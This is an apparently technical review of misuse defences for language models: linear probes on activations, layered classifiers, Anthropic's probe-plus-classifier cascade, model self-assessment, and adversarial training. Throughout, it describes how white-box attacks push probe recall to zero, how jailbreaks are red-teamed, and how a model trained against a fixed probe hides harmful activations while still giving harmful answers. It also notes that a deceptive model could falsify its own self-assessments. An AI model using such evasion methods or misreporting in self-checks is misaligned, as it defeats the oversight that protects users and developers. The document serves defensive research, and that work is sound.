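The static results also have a serious weakness, because a classifier could separate the harmful and harmless training examples by subject alone. The harmful ones were 1,000 prompts for sexually explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 sentences about happy home life. The three robustness benchmarks also consist of prompts for image generators, and Sentinel raised no false alarms on any of them.

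Sentinel did much worse on a more varied benchmark that included social media posts. Its accuracy there was about 84% for every model, but the published precision and recall imply that about 84% of the inputs were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have been just as accurate. The same figures imply that Sentinel flagged more than 90% of the harmless inputs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its recall was only 5% to 26%.

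Liu and colleagues ran a separate adaptive test in which the attacker knew the chosen layers, the probes' weights and the thresholds. The attack always succeeded against a detector that read one layer, taking 13 steps on average. When the detector read several layers, the success rate rose from 17% but levelled off at no more than 58%, even with up to 500 steps. They explain that a change that lowered the score at one layer often raised it at another.

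This is good evidence that reading several layers can make a particular attack much harder. But 58% is far too high for a detector meant to stop a capable white-box attacker, and it conflicts with the paper's statement that accuracy stays above 94% under such attacks. The search may also have stopped improving because of its own limits, and a better one might succeed more often.

It is also unclear what the 58% measures. The description suggests that the attack had to get past separate probes at all the chosen layers, which would be harder than getting past the single classifier that Sentinel uses. The paper doesn't report how many of the successful inputs also produced harmful answers. Another attack failed every time, but it had to meet an extra condition that a real attacker would have no reason to accept.

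### When a second probe adds nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a pair of linear probes and counted a success only if the model also gave a harmful answer. The probes read an early and a middle layer of Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model that is easy to jailbreak. A flag from either probe blocked the request, and the attacker knew the defence. The success rates over 300 attempts were:

| Defence | Attack success |
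|---|---|
| No probe | 74% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% |
| Both probes | 75% |

The differences could be due to chance. Before the attack, the middle-layer probe flagged 89% of the same harmful requests and the early-layer probe flagged 21%. Neither flagged any of the attacked versions.

The early-layer probe was weak. Its AUROC was 0.643 for separating harmful from harmless requests but 0.866 for separating two collections of harmless prompts, so it responded more to the source of a text than to harm. The test therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from several good probes, but it shows that an extra layer can add false alarms without stopping any attacks. Both thresholds were set to flag about 1% of ordinary instructions, but the middle-layer probe flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests and the early-layer probe flagged 7%. Adding the two probes' false-positive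 rates on ordinary instructions would have greatly underestimated the false alarms on this benchmark.

The study also shows why a developer can't estimate the strength of a pair of probes by testing each one alone. In separate attacks, both probes failed on the same 67% of requests. The pair wouldn't necessarily stop the other third, because the attacks involve chance. Given how closely the study found runs on the unprotected model to agree, two such runs would also both succeed on only about 67% of requests. When the attack targeted both probes together, the apparent benefit of pairing them disappeared.

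A high catch rate can also be misleading. On Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily, the middle-layer probe caught 48 of 100 attacked requests in one run. The attack on the unprotected model had succeeded on only one of those 48, so the probe mostly blocked requests that would have failed anyway.

### Two directions at the same layer

Even a single layer can offer more than one way to detect harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) trained linear probes on 12 small models, using only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples for each probe. The probes' mean AUROC was 0.982, and their mean recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 79.7%. A probe's direction is its weight vector scaled to length 1.

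On the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared the directions from two ways of reading the same layer. One took the largest value of each activation component across the request's tokens, as Schwarz had done. The other used only the last token before the model's answer. The two directions were 73 degrees apart on average. Random directions were about 88 degrees from a harm direction in these models, so the two were only weakly related.

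Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction v from every activation x:

x′ = x − (x·v)v

This sets the activation's component along v to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The AUROC of new probes trained on the last token fell by 0.19 to 0.40. Probes based on the largest values were almost unaffected. Their AUROC changed by at most 0.02 after retraining and fell by at most 0.004 even without it.

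The probes provide real redundancy, because destroying the signal one relies on left another working. One probe could therefore catch an attacker who knows only about the other. If the same change reached both readings, moving an activation directly against one probe's direction would lower the other's score by only 29% as much, because the two directions are 73 degrees apart and the cosine of that angle is 0.29.

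An attacker who knows both directions can target both. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, the shortest change that gets past two probes 73 degrees apart is only 24% longer than the shortest that gets past one. In practice the two readings use different tokens, so the required change could be longer or shorter than this. Removing a direction also affects harmful and harmless requests alike, whereas an attacker changes only the harmful ones and can push their scores well below those of ordinary requests.

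The two probes also share information despite the angle between them. When Llorente-Saguer applied each probe's direction to the other probe's activations, it separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99. A rewording that makes a request look less harmful overall could therefore lower both scores. Llorente-Saguer didn't test this, and names adversarial inputs as the most likely weakness of the results. The study also didn't test last-token probes after removing the direction found from the largest values, so it is unknown whether the redundancy is mutual.

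Llorente-Saguer removed the direction found from the largest values in the raw request and trained a new probe on the same kind of reading. The new probe's AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.68. Most of the linearly readable signal in that reading lay along one direction, so a second linear probe there would have added little. A developer who wants a backup probe should try a different token position or pooling rule as well as a different layer, and then test all the probes together against attacks.

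## Adding a second classifier

Probes that read the same model use much of the same information, so a rewording that makes a request look less harmful can lower all their scores at once. For a more independent check, a developer can add a separate language model that reads the text of the exchange, but this stops additional attacks only if the text classifier catches inputs that the probes miss.

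### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a probe and a text classifier each miss 10% of attacks, and the system flags an exchange if either one fires. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for two safeguards gives

P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%

Of the attacks that get past the probe, the text classifier then catches only 45%, instead of 90%.

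Attackers can also keep changing an input until nothing flags it. If each attempt were a random draw, an attacker facing one classifier would need 10 attempts on average. A second classifier with independent errors would raise that to 100, or to only 18 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Real attackers learn from their failures and need fewer. A correlation measured on old attacks can be too low, because nobody designed those attacks to defeat both classifiers at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed's two probes seemed to protect each other in separate tests, but not when the attack targeted both.

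Classifiers tend to make the same errors when they share training examples, labels or an underlying model, so a developer can try to vary these. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes a system for detecting harmful posts on German social media that came first in all four parts of a competition. For each part, the system combined nine classifiers that differed in their language model, their training method and the range of categories they had to distinguish. The team attributes the result to the classifiers making independent errors rather than to a stronger single model. The competition measured ordinary mistakes, so its results don't show whether such variety helps against someone trying to evade all nine classifiers.

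### Ensembles and cascades

An ensemble combines the scores of several classifiers into one decision, whereas a cascade runs the classifier that needs more compute only on inputs flagged by the one that needs less. The table shows results for two classifiers that each have a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The correlation of 0.5 applies to both misses and false positives.

| Rule | Attacks missed, independent errors | Attacks missed, correlation 0.5 | False-positive rate, independent errors | False-positive rate, correlation 0.5 |
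|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Flag if either fires | 1% | 5.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Flag only if both fire | 19% | 14.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

A simple cascade follows the rule in the bottom row, because it blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. It uses less compute and raises fewer false alarms than running the more compute-intensive classifier on everything, but it also misses more attacks, since an attacker has to get past only one of the two classifiers, whichever is easier. Correlated misses improve a cascade's recall, because the attacks that the first stage fails to pass on are often ones that the second would have missed anyway.

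In practice, developers give the first stage a low threshold so that it passes on nearly every attack. Suppose it escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 98% of those it receives. The recall of the whole cascade is

0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%

Out of 1,000 harmful exchanges, 50 never reach the second stage and another 19 get past it. A perfect second stage would raise recall only to 95%.

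*Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) measures this kind of loss in a three-stage system. The system got all three labels right on 71.7% of 1,321 validation examples. Mistakes at the first stage accounted for 19.6% of the errors, and no improvement to the later stages could have corrected them. These were ordinary examples, whereas an attacker who discovered the first stage's weakness could exploit it in every request.

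### Recovering what the first stage misses

Lowering the first threshold reduces the number of harmful exchanges that the first stage misses. If the share of harmful exchanges escalated rises from 95% to 99%, the cascade's recall rises from 93.1% to at most 97%. The gain may be smaller because the extra exchanges look less suspicious and may also be harder for the second stage to detect. If the share of all traffic escalated also rises from 5% to 10%, a service with 10 million exchanges a day has to review a million of them at the second stage instead of 500,000, and it will block some of the additional harmless ones by mistake.

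How much escalating more traffic adds to total compute depends on how much the first stage uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade of two text classifiers in which the first uses about a third as much compute per input as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the total, so doubling the share escalated would add only about 23%. When the first stage is a probe, the second stage uses nearly all the compute, so doubling the share escalated nearly doubles the total. That total is still small, so a developer with a probe can lower the escalation threshold further.

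The first stage can also screen for a broad topic instead of harmful content. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI has used a fast topic classifier that checks whether content relates to biology and calls a more compute-intensive classifier only if it does. A topic classifier would block many legitimate researchers if it made the final decision, but as a first stage it only passes their content to the second classifier. An attacker has to hide the whole subject to avoid that second check.

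The probe can also classify some inputs on its own. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade for Gemini that uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It allows inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone. Moving the thresholds closer together saves compute, but the probe then decides more inputs without the language model.

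A developer can also review a random sample of the exchanges that the first stage didn't escalate. Sending 1% of the 9.5 million unescalated daily exchanges to the second stage would increase that stage's work by 19%. If 1,000 of the 10 million daily exchanges are harmful and 50 of them go unescalated, the sample would find a missed harmful exchange about once every two days. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would also produce about 95 false alarms a day.

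Random review is therefore a poor way to catch individual attacks, but it can reveal a large failure. If somebody found a way past the first stage and used it 10,000 times a day, about 100 of those exchanges would appear in the sample. The review also gives an estimate of the first stage's miss rate, though the estimate will be too low if the second stage tends to miss the same exchanges.

### Anthropic's all-layer probe

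*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes how Anthropic moved from text classifiers alone to a system that combines a text classifier with a probe. The researchers first built a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that joins each token's activations from every layer into one vector. Probing every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters takes a few hundred thousand operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

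The probe's training combines the two techniques described earlier, a 16-token average of its scores and a loss that gives the most weight to the highest-scoring windows. In use, an exponential average replaces the 16-token average because it requires storing only one number between tokens. The training labels were probabilities from a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, although ordinary yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the available training data didn't improve the probe.

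The team tested it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer and the classifier never flagged it. The team set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

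The probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed when it used all layers, and more when it used fewer. Removing either the averaging or the weighted loss also made it worse, and removing both made it worse still. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through. These comparisons help in choosing a design, but the test was a static replay. It also counted an attack as stopped even if the flag came after some harmful content had appeared, so the true success rate may be higher.

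On the same test, the probe beat a very small text classifier and nearly matched a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to use it alone to block users.

### Combining the probe with a text classifier

The researchers then combined pairs of classifiers by taking a weighted average of their scores before the sigmoid. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair costs more to run. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the results for every pair, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

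To explain the difference, the team measured rank correlation, which is how similarly two classifiers order the same attacks from least to most suspicious. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier than between the two text classifiers, which suggests that the probe adds different information. However, rank correlation covers all the attacks, and a defender needs to know how often both classifiers give the same attack a low score. The combined pair's better results are more direct evidence, at least for recorded attacks.

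The cause of the lower correlation is less certain. The probe reads activations rather than text, and it reads them from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than those the two text classifiers are based on. Either difference could make its errors less similar to theirs. Karne found that most pairs of monitors shared more misses than chance would predict, so a probe won't necessarily complement a text classifier.

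The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses both a cascade and an ensemble. A probe on that model scores every exchange as the answer is being written. If the score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system makes its decision from a combined score:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_text

Imagine that the system refuses when this score is above 0. A chemist's question might score 1 on the probe and −3 on the text classifier, giving −0.8, so the chemist gets an answer. A disguised attack might score 4 on the probe and −2 on the text classifier, giving 1.3, so the system refuses it even though the text classifier alone would have allowed it. (The weights don't mean that the probe has 55% of the influence, because that also depends on how widely each classifier's scores vary.)

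Keeping the probe's score in the final decision protects against attacks that fool only the text classifier. It doesn't protect against attacks that fool the probe, because an exchange that scores below the first threshold never reaches the text classifier. The system's security therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to lower the probe's score while still getting a useful answer.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, argues that an attacker can trick the model's final output but that manipulating its internal representations is much harder. The white-box attacks that reduced a probe's recall to zero show that this isn't true for every attacker. Ordinary users have a harder task because they can't see activations or compute scores, and Anthropic's red-teaming gives some evidence of how hard it is.

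### Results in deployment and under attack

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without applying them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of what it received. A probe with this many false alarms would be unusable alone but works well as a first stage. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% compute for traffic to its larger Claude Opus 4 model.

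For the red-teaming, Anthropic paid outside participants to find jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about dangerous weapons. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability (an attack that works on more than five of the questions) and no universal jailbreak (one that works on all eight). The table compares these results with those of three earlier systems.

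| System | Guarded model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Compute, relative to the oldest system | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
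| Probe, then probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system needs about an eighth as much compute as the cascade without a probe. Some of the earlier savings came from updating the Haiku-based classifier and its software, which alone cut the compute needed to run it to about a third.

Anthropic reports that its final system's refusal rate is 87% lower than that of the first Constitutional Classifiers, which refused 0.38% of traffic. The improvement is less impressive against a newer version of that design, which refused only 0.073%, making the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems in between. These rates come from different periods and models, and they include refusals of harmful requests.

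The discovery rates give weaker evidence of greater robustness, mainly because the final system's rate is based on one discovery. If that system had been as vulnerable as the cascade of text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance would have been about 12%. These calculations treat every attempt as independent, but participants refine the same attack over many attempts, so the true uncertainty is greater.

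The systems also guarded different models. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's own training as well as the classifiers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have refused attacks that an older model would have answered. When comparing the first two systems, the researchers argue that this difference matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. That argument is weaker for the final system because its probe reads the guarded model's activations, which change when the model is replaced.

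Anthropic also changed the contest rules for the last two systems. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with the grading criteria, to practise on. Participants no longer had to spend credits on attempts. Better preparation and higher rewards could make attackers more successful, but free attempts could lower the number of discoveries per attempt by encouraging people to try more, so the net effect is unknown.

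Participants in the paid program found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers. According to a footnote, experts outside the program did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper reports no comparable expert result for the final system, so the lack of a reported universal jailbreak for that system shows only that the program's participants didn't find one in the time they spent.

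Despite those limits, the results support adding a text classifier to a probe. The combination uses very little compute, and it withstood many attempts by people who were paid to defeat it and could see what it blocked. Few other probe-based defences have faced such a test.

### Asking the model to assess itself

A separate check on every conversation can cover the exchanges that a cascade's first stage lets through, which its later stages never review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then reports, with a one-sentence explanation, whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused.

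This takes little compute because the model's intermediate results for the conversation are still in memory, so the model only has to process the new instruction and write a few tokens. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the added compute at less than 2%. According to the article, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, first wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate, and reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for matching the expected format, categories and priority.

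Zhang and colleagues report that, with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had judged potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another AI classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. If the stronger classifier found 90% of all harmful conversations, self-assessment would have found at least 70% of them.

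The 78% also appears to include requests that Claude refused, since the assessment covers the request and reports refusals separately. Karne's monitors caught refused requests much more often than answered ones. If self-assessment does the same, its recall on conversations in which Claude helped could be considerably lower.

A 1% false-positive rate is far too high for blocking users directly. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to its safety team. Grouping helps because a harmless customer with 100 conversations should get only about one false flag. It helps less when errors correlate within an account, since a security company whose normal work resembles an attack might get dozens of false flags. Anthropic can reduce this problem by noting in the assessment instruction that a customer is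 authorised to study particular software.

The method is also much weaker when used to block conversations as they happen. 凤凰网 reports that blocking based on self-assessment would reduce the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%. It attributes this to the feedback that blocking gives attackers, who can keep rewording a request until it gets through. Reviewing conversations silently avoids this feedback, but the harmful answer reaches the user before anyone acts.

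### How independent is a model that judges itself?

Self-assessment uses the same weights that produced the answer, with the attacker's text still in context. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that this is its main weakness. A small moderation model may understand less, but it hasn't already been manipulated by the prompt that made the main model comply. Self-assessment works against such a prompt only if the model can detect the manipulation after answering.

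However, a weaker external classifier may fail to detect harm in a request disguised as a riddle or cipher. The model usually has to work out what such a request means to answer it usefully, so it has the understanding needed to recognise the harm. Zhang and colleagues expect self-assessment to improve as models become more capable. 凤凰网 reports that, across four model sizes, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. Recall on cyberattacks and fraud also barely fell when the researchers removed examples of those harms from the training data.

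Anthropic's experience shows that the method doesn't simply repeat the errors of the company's other safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified. In one example from 凤凰网, the method found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. These discoveries don't show how many of the method's errors differ from those of the other safeguards.

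To measure how independent self-assessment is of the probe and the text classifier, researchers would have to collect successful attacks that both missed and count how many self-assessment flagged. They would also need to repeat the test with attacks designed to make the model answer and then describe the conversation as harmless. Without these results, a developer shouldn't multiply the miss rates of self-assessment and the other classifiers as if their errors were independent.

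Claude learned its assessments from a stronger model, so it can inherit that model's errors, and a test that uses similar labels won't reveal them. A model that had learned to deceive people could give false assessments. This matters mostly for detecting the model's own misbehavior, but it would also affect misuse detection if the model gave them to protect a user.

### Failures that affect every layer

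Developers usually use several kinds of safeguard. Anthropic combines its classifiers with access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also describes layered protections against misuse for the models the company offers to outside users. But even classifiers with independent errors can fail together if they depend on the same software.

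The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case from 2026. A setting meant only for internal use switched off both blocking and the logging of flagged traffic for the contractors' conversations, so the monitoring that should have revealed the missing blocks had nothing to review. According to Anthropic, before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have gained this access by getting a job with one of its suppliers.

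Anthropic could investigate afterwards only because it still had the transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent during the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from its own teams. *Constitutional Classifiers++* had already warned that infrastructure bugs can act as effective jailbreaks. A developer who adds a second classifier should therefore check that no single setting can disable both, and regularly send known harmful test requests through the complete system to confirm that each layer still responds.

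## Training the detector and the model against attacks

A second classifier gives an attacker another obstacle but doesn't make the probe harder to fool. Adversarial training is meant to do that, by training on examples or changes chosen to make the current system fail. A developer can apply it to the probe or to the language model whose activations the probe reads.

### The worst loss within a set of changes

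Ordinary training lowers the average loss on examples as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an allowed change can cause. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) writes this as a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E[ max_(δ ∈ S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights being trained, x is an example with label y, and E is the average over all examples. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and δ is one of them. The inner part finds the change that raises the loss L the most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, training alternates between the two. For text, x + δ stands for the text after any permitted change, such as a rewording.

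For a linear probe, the inner part has an exact solution if the attacker can move an activation by at most a distance ε. The worst such move lowers a harmful example's score s by ε‖w‖, so training uses s − ε‖w‖ in place of s. In the earlier example, w had length 2 and a request scored 3 above the threshold. With ε = 1.5, training treats that request as if it were exactly at the threshold and keeps adjusting the weights to widen its margin.

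Wider margins can cause more false alarms. Suppose a harmful request lies 1 unit above the boundary and its harmless twin lies 1 unit below. An attacker who can lower the harmful request by 1.5 units puts it 0.5 below the boundary. Lowering the boundary by 0.75 catches the attack and still clears the twin. But if the attacker can lower the request by 2.5, it ends up below the twin, and any boundary low enough to catch it also flags the twin. The developer then has to accept the false alarm, allow the attack or find a probe that puts the two requests further apart.

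Any protection applies only to the changes in S. The 2019 survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. Even within S, training usually finds only an approximate worst case, so a better search may find a more damaging change.

Adversarial training can change a model's activations directly instead of its input text. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* describes this method, which is meant to cover broad classes of failure without an example of each. However, some of the training may be wasted on activation changes that no text could produce.

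### Retraining the detector on its failures

The simplest option is to retrain the probe and leave the language model unchanged. The developer collects harmful exchanges the probe missed, for instance from automated red teaming, and adds them to the training data labeled "harmful". The developer then retrains the probe and uses harmless traffic to set a new threshold. The older examples have to stay in the training set, or the probe may start missing attacks it used to catch.

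The probe can also learn a shortcut from the new examples, such as flagging an unusual format that all the missed attacks share. Adding harmless requests in the same format makes this less likely.

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) measures the benefit of repeated adversarial training for a detector that reads text instead of activations. Leaving this training out lowered accuracy from 85.59% to 81.70% under known attacks and from 82.91% to 79.29% under new ones. The 3.6-point gain on new attacks suggests that the detector learned more than the attacks it had trained on. Using only one language model, BERT, also lowered F1 under known attacks from 84.85% to 75.99%. These figures don't show recall at a low false-positive rate, and a probe might benefit more or less from adversarial training than a text classifier does.

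An attacker with white-box access who can respond to each new version is much harder to stop. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, a probe retrained for more than 70 rounds caught every earlier attack but still missed the next one. Retraining therefore works well against known attacks. It may also slow down users without white-box access, who have to find each new weakness by trial and error.

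### Training the model to keep harm visible

A developer who can change the language model can train it to produce activations that are easier for the probe to classify. This method is called obfuscated adversarial training, because "obfuscated" activations look harmless to a detector while the model gives a harmful answer. The developer trains a probe, freezes it, and searches for changes that hide harmful requests from it. The developer then updates the language model until the probe flags the changed requests again, and repeats the search and the update. In the formula, θ is now the language model's weights, and L is the loss of the fixed probe on that model's activations.

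*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that, on Llama-3-8B, this training increased the number of search steps needed for a successful white-box attack from 256 to 16,384, but recall still fell to zero.

A 2026 case study examined the internals of two models trained this way, the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Each had six fixed linear probes at different layers. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones. The attacker had white-box access and could alter the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, which gives more freedom than writing text.

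The harm signal was strongest where each layer's attention and MLP parts write their outputs to the residual stream. There, the adapter's main output direction had a cosine of 0.59 to 0.66 with the probe's direction in the smaller model and 0.76 to 0.78 in the larger one. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and random directions would be close to 0.) To test whether this alignment mattered, the study removed the part of the adapter's output weights along the probe's direction. Under the weakest attack, this lowered average probe scores by 0.025 in the smaller model and 0.047 in the larger one, compared with removing a random part of the same size, so the adapter was helping the probes detect harm.

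Other adapter weights read from the residual stream and change what reaches these output points. Switching them off also changed the signal, mostly through the model's original weights, so the signal depended on computation throughout the network as well as on the weights that wrote it.

The table shows how the probes performed as the attack became stronger. At the thresholds used, the probes flagged 1% of harmless examples. An automated judge rated the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 1.

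| Search steps | Responses flagged, 1B | Responses flagged, 3B | Mean harm rating, 1B | Mean harm rating, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.7% | 61.7% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1.7% | 35.0% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 128 | 0% | 13.3% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 0% | 0% | 0.81 | 0.81 |

When the attack was not designed to evade the probes, they flagged every response at every strength, so a test without an adaptive attack would have made this defence look perfect. The probes also flagged 95% to 100% of unaltered harmful requests, most of which the models refused, so they were apparently detecting harmful requests rather than harmful answers.

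Stronger attacks overcame the adapter differently in the two models. In the smaller model, the adapter still pushed the activations toward the harmful side, but by only 1% to 2% as much as the attack changed them. In the larger model, the strongest attack also removed about 65% of the adapter's usual contribution. The direction the probes use was still present in the weights, but the attacked inputs barely activated it.

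The study had only one trained model of each size and no matched control, such as the same model trained without the attacks. It therefore can't show that adversarial training produced this alignment, or that the larger model resisted attacks longer because of its size. The results also come from just 20 harmful prompts, each attacked three times. They do show that a model can learn a signal that helps the probe but fail to keep that signal active under attack.

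### Training the model against a probe's score

Developers can also use a probe to train a model to behave better. They have the model write answers, score them with the probe and adjust the model's weights to lower the scores. But the model may keep giving harmful answers and only learn to produce activations that the probe doesn't flag. For this reason, some people argue that developers should never train a model against the tools they use to monitor it.

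*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this concern on two models that readily answer harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct altered to stop it refusing. At each training step, the model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The training then lowers this loss:

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z_t) + β × KL

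The probe's score for token t is z_t, and scores above 0 count as harmful. The first term is zero for tokens that score below −1. KL measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how strongly training penalises this drift.

The researchers compared keeping the probe fixed, updating it from its current weights after every change to the model, and retraining it from scratch after every change. Updating and retraining used the same 1,500 labelled answers as the original probe, but with activations from the current model. The table gives the results for a single linear probe. An automated judge rated harm from 0 to 1 on 40 new harmful requests. The last two columns show how well a newly trained probe could separate harmful from harmless text afterwards.

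| Probe used in training | Harm rating, Mistral | Harm rating, Llama | New probe's AUROC, Mistral | New probe's AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

When the probe was held fixed during training, its part of the loss fell to zero, but the models still gave many harmful answers. Training had shifted the activations for both harmful and harmless answers in the direction that lowers the probe's score. Suppose harmful answers score 3 and harmless ones −3, with the threshold at 0. If training lowers every score by 5, the scores become −2 and −8. The probe then flags nothing, although a threshold of −5 would still separate the two groups.

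The updated and retrained probes could follow this shift, and they rotated by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction. The models could therefore no longer reduce the loss for long by evading one fixed direction, and their answers became much less harmful.

### Why a fixed probe can stop being evidence

A low score is evidence that an answer is harmless only if harmful answers get low scores less often than harmless ones. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and the detector gives low scores to 5% of the harmful answers and 95% of the harmless ones. An answer with a low score then has only about a 0.6% chance of being harmful. If training makes every answer score low but leaves 10% of them harmful, that chance rises to 10% and the score provides no information. A developer who looked only at the score would think that training had removed the harm.

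Updating the probe reduces this problem, but training still tries to lower the probe's score. The developer therefore needs a separate measure of success, such as ratings of the answers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses such ratings and also trains new probes on the finished models. The AUROCs of these probes barely changed, which is good evidence that training had not erased the information about harm.

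The result is less reassuring for someone who needs a working detector, because the paper doesn't report the new probes' recall at a low false-positive rate. The main test also used answers from a public dataset, so it doesn't show whether a new probe would detect harmful answers written by the trained models. In one example, a model answered a request about a bomb with a harmless recipe, and the new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Some of the remaining signal may therefore reflect the subject of the request.

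Training against a probe also gives the model no example of a good refusal. With updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' answers to harmful prompts. The models more often changed the subject, pretended to comply or produced garbled text. They refused at most 6% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, but this count could miss harmless questions that received irrelevant answers. For Llama with the updated linear probe, accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics held steady, but its score for following instructions fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

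The improvement was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning one of the trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations raised its harm rating from 0.09 to 0.83, while the same fine-tuning raised the rating of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct only from 0.11 to 0.12. A developer who offers fine-tuning therefore shouldn't rely on this training alone. The trained models did resist two standard attacks, but neither attack targeted the probes, so these results don't show that the training defends against adaptive attackers.

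### Activation watermarking

The methods so far use directions that an attacker with a copy of the model could probably find by training another probe. Activation watermarking, which Aremu and colleagues introduced in March 2026, instead trains the model to mark harmful answers with a secret direction. It works as follows:

1. The provider chooses a secret key, a number that determines a random vector w for a layer of the model.
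2. The provider fine-tunes the model so that activations point toward w when an answer is harmful and toward −w when it is harmless.
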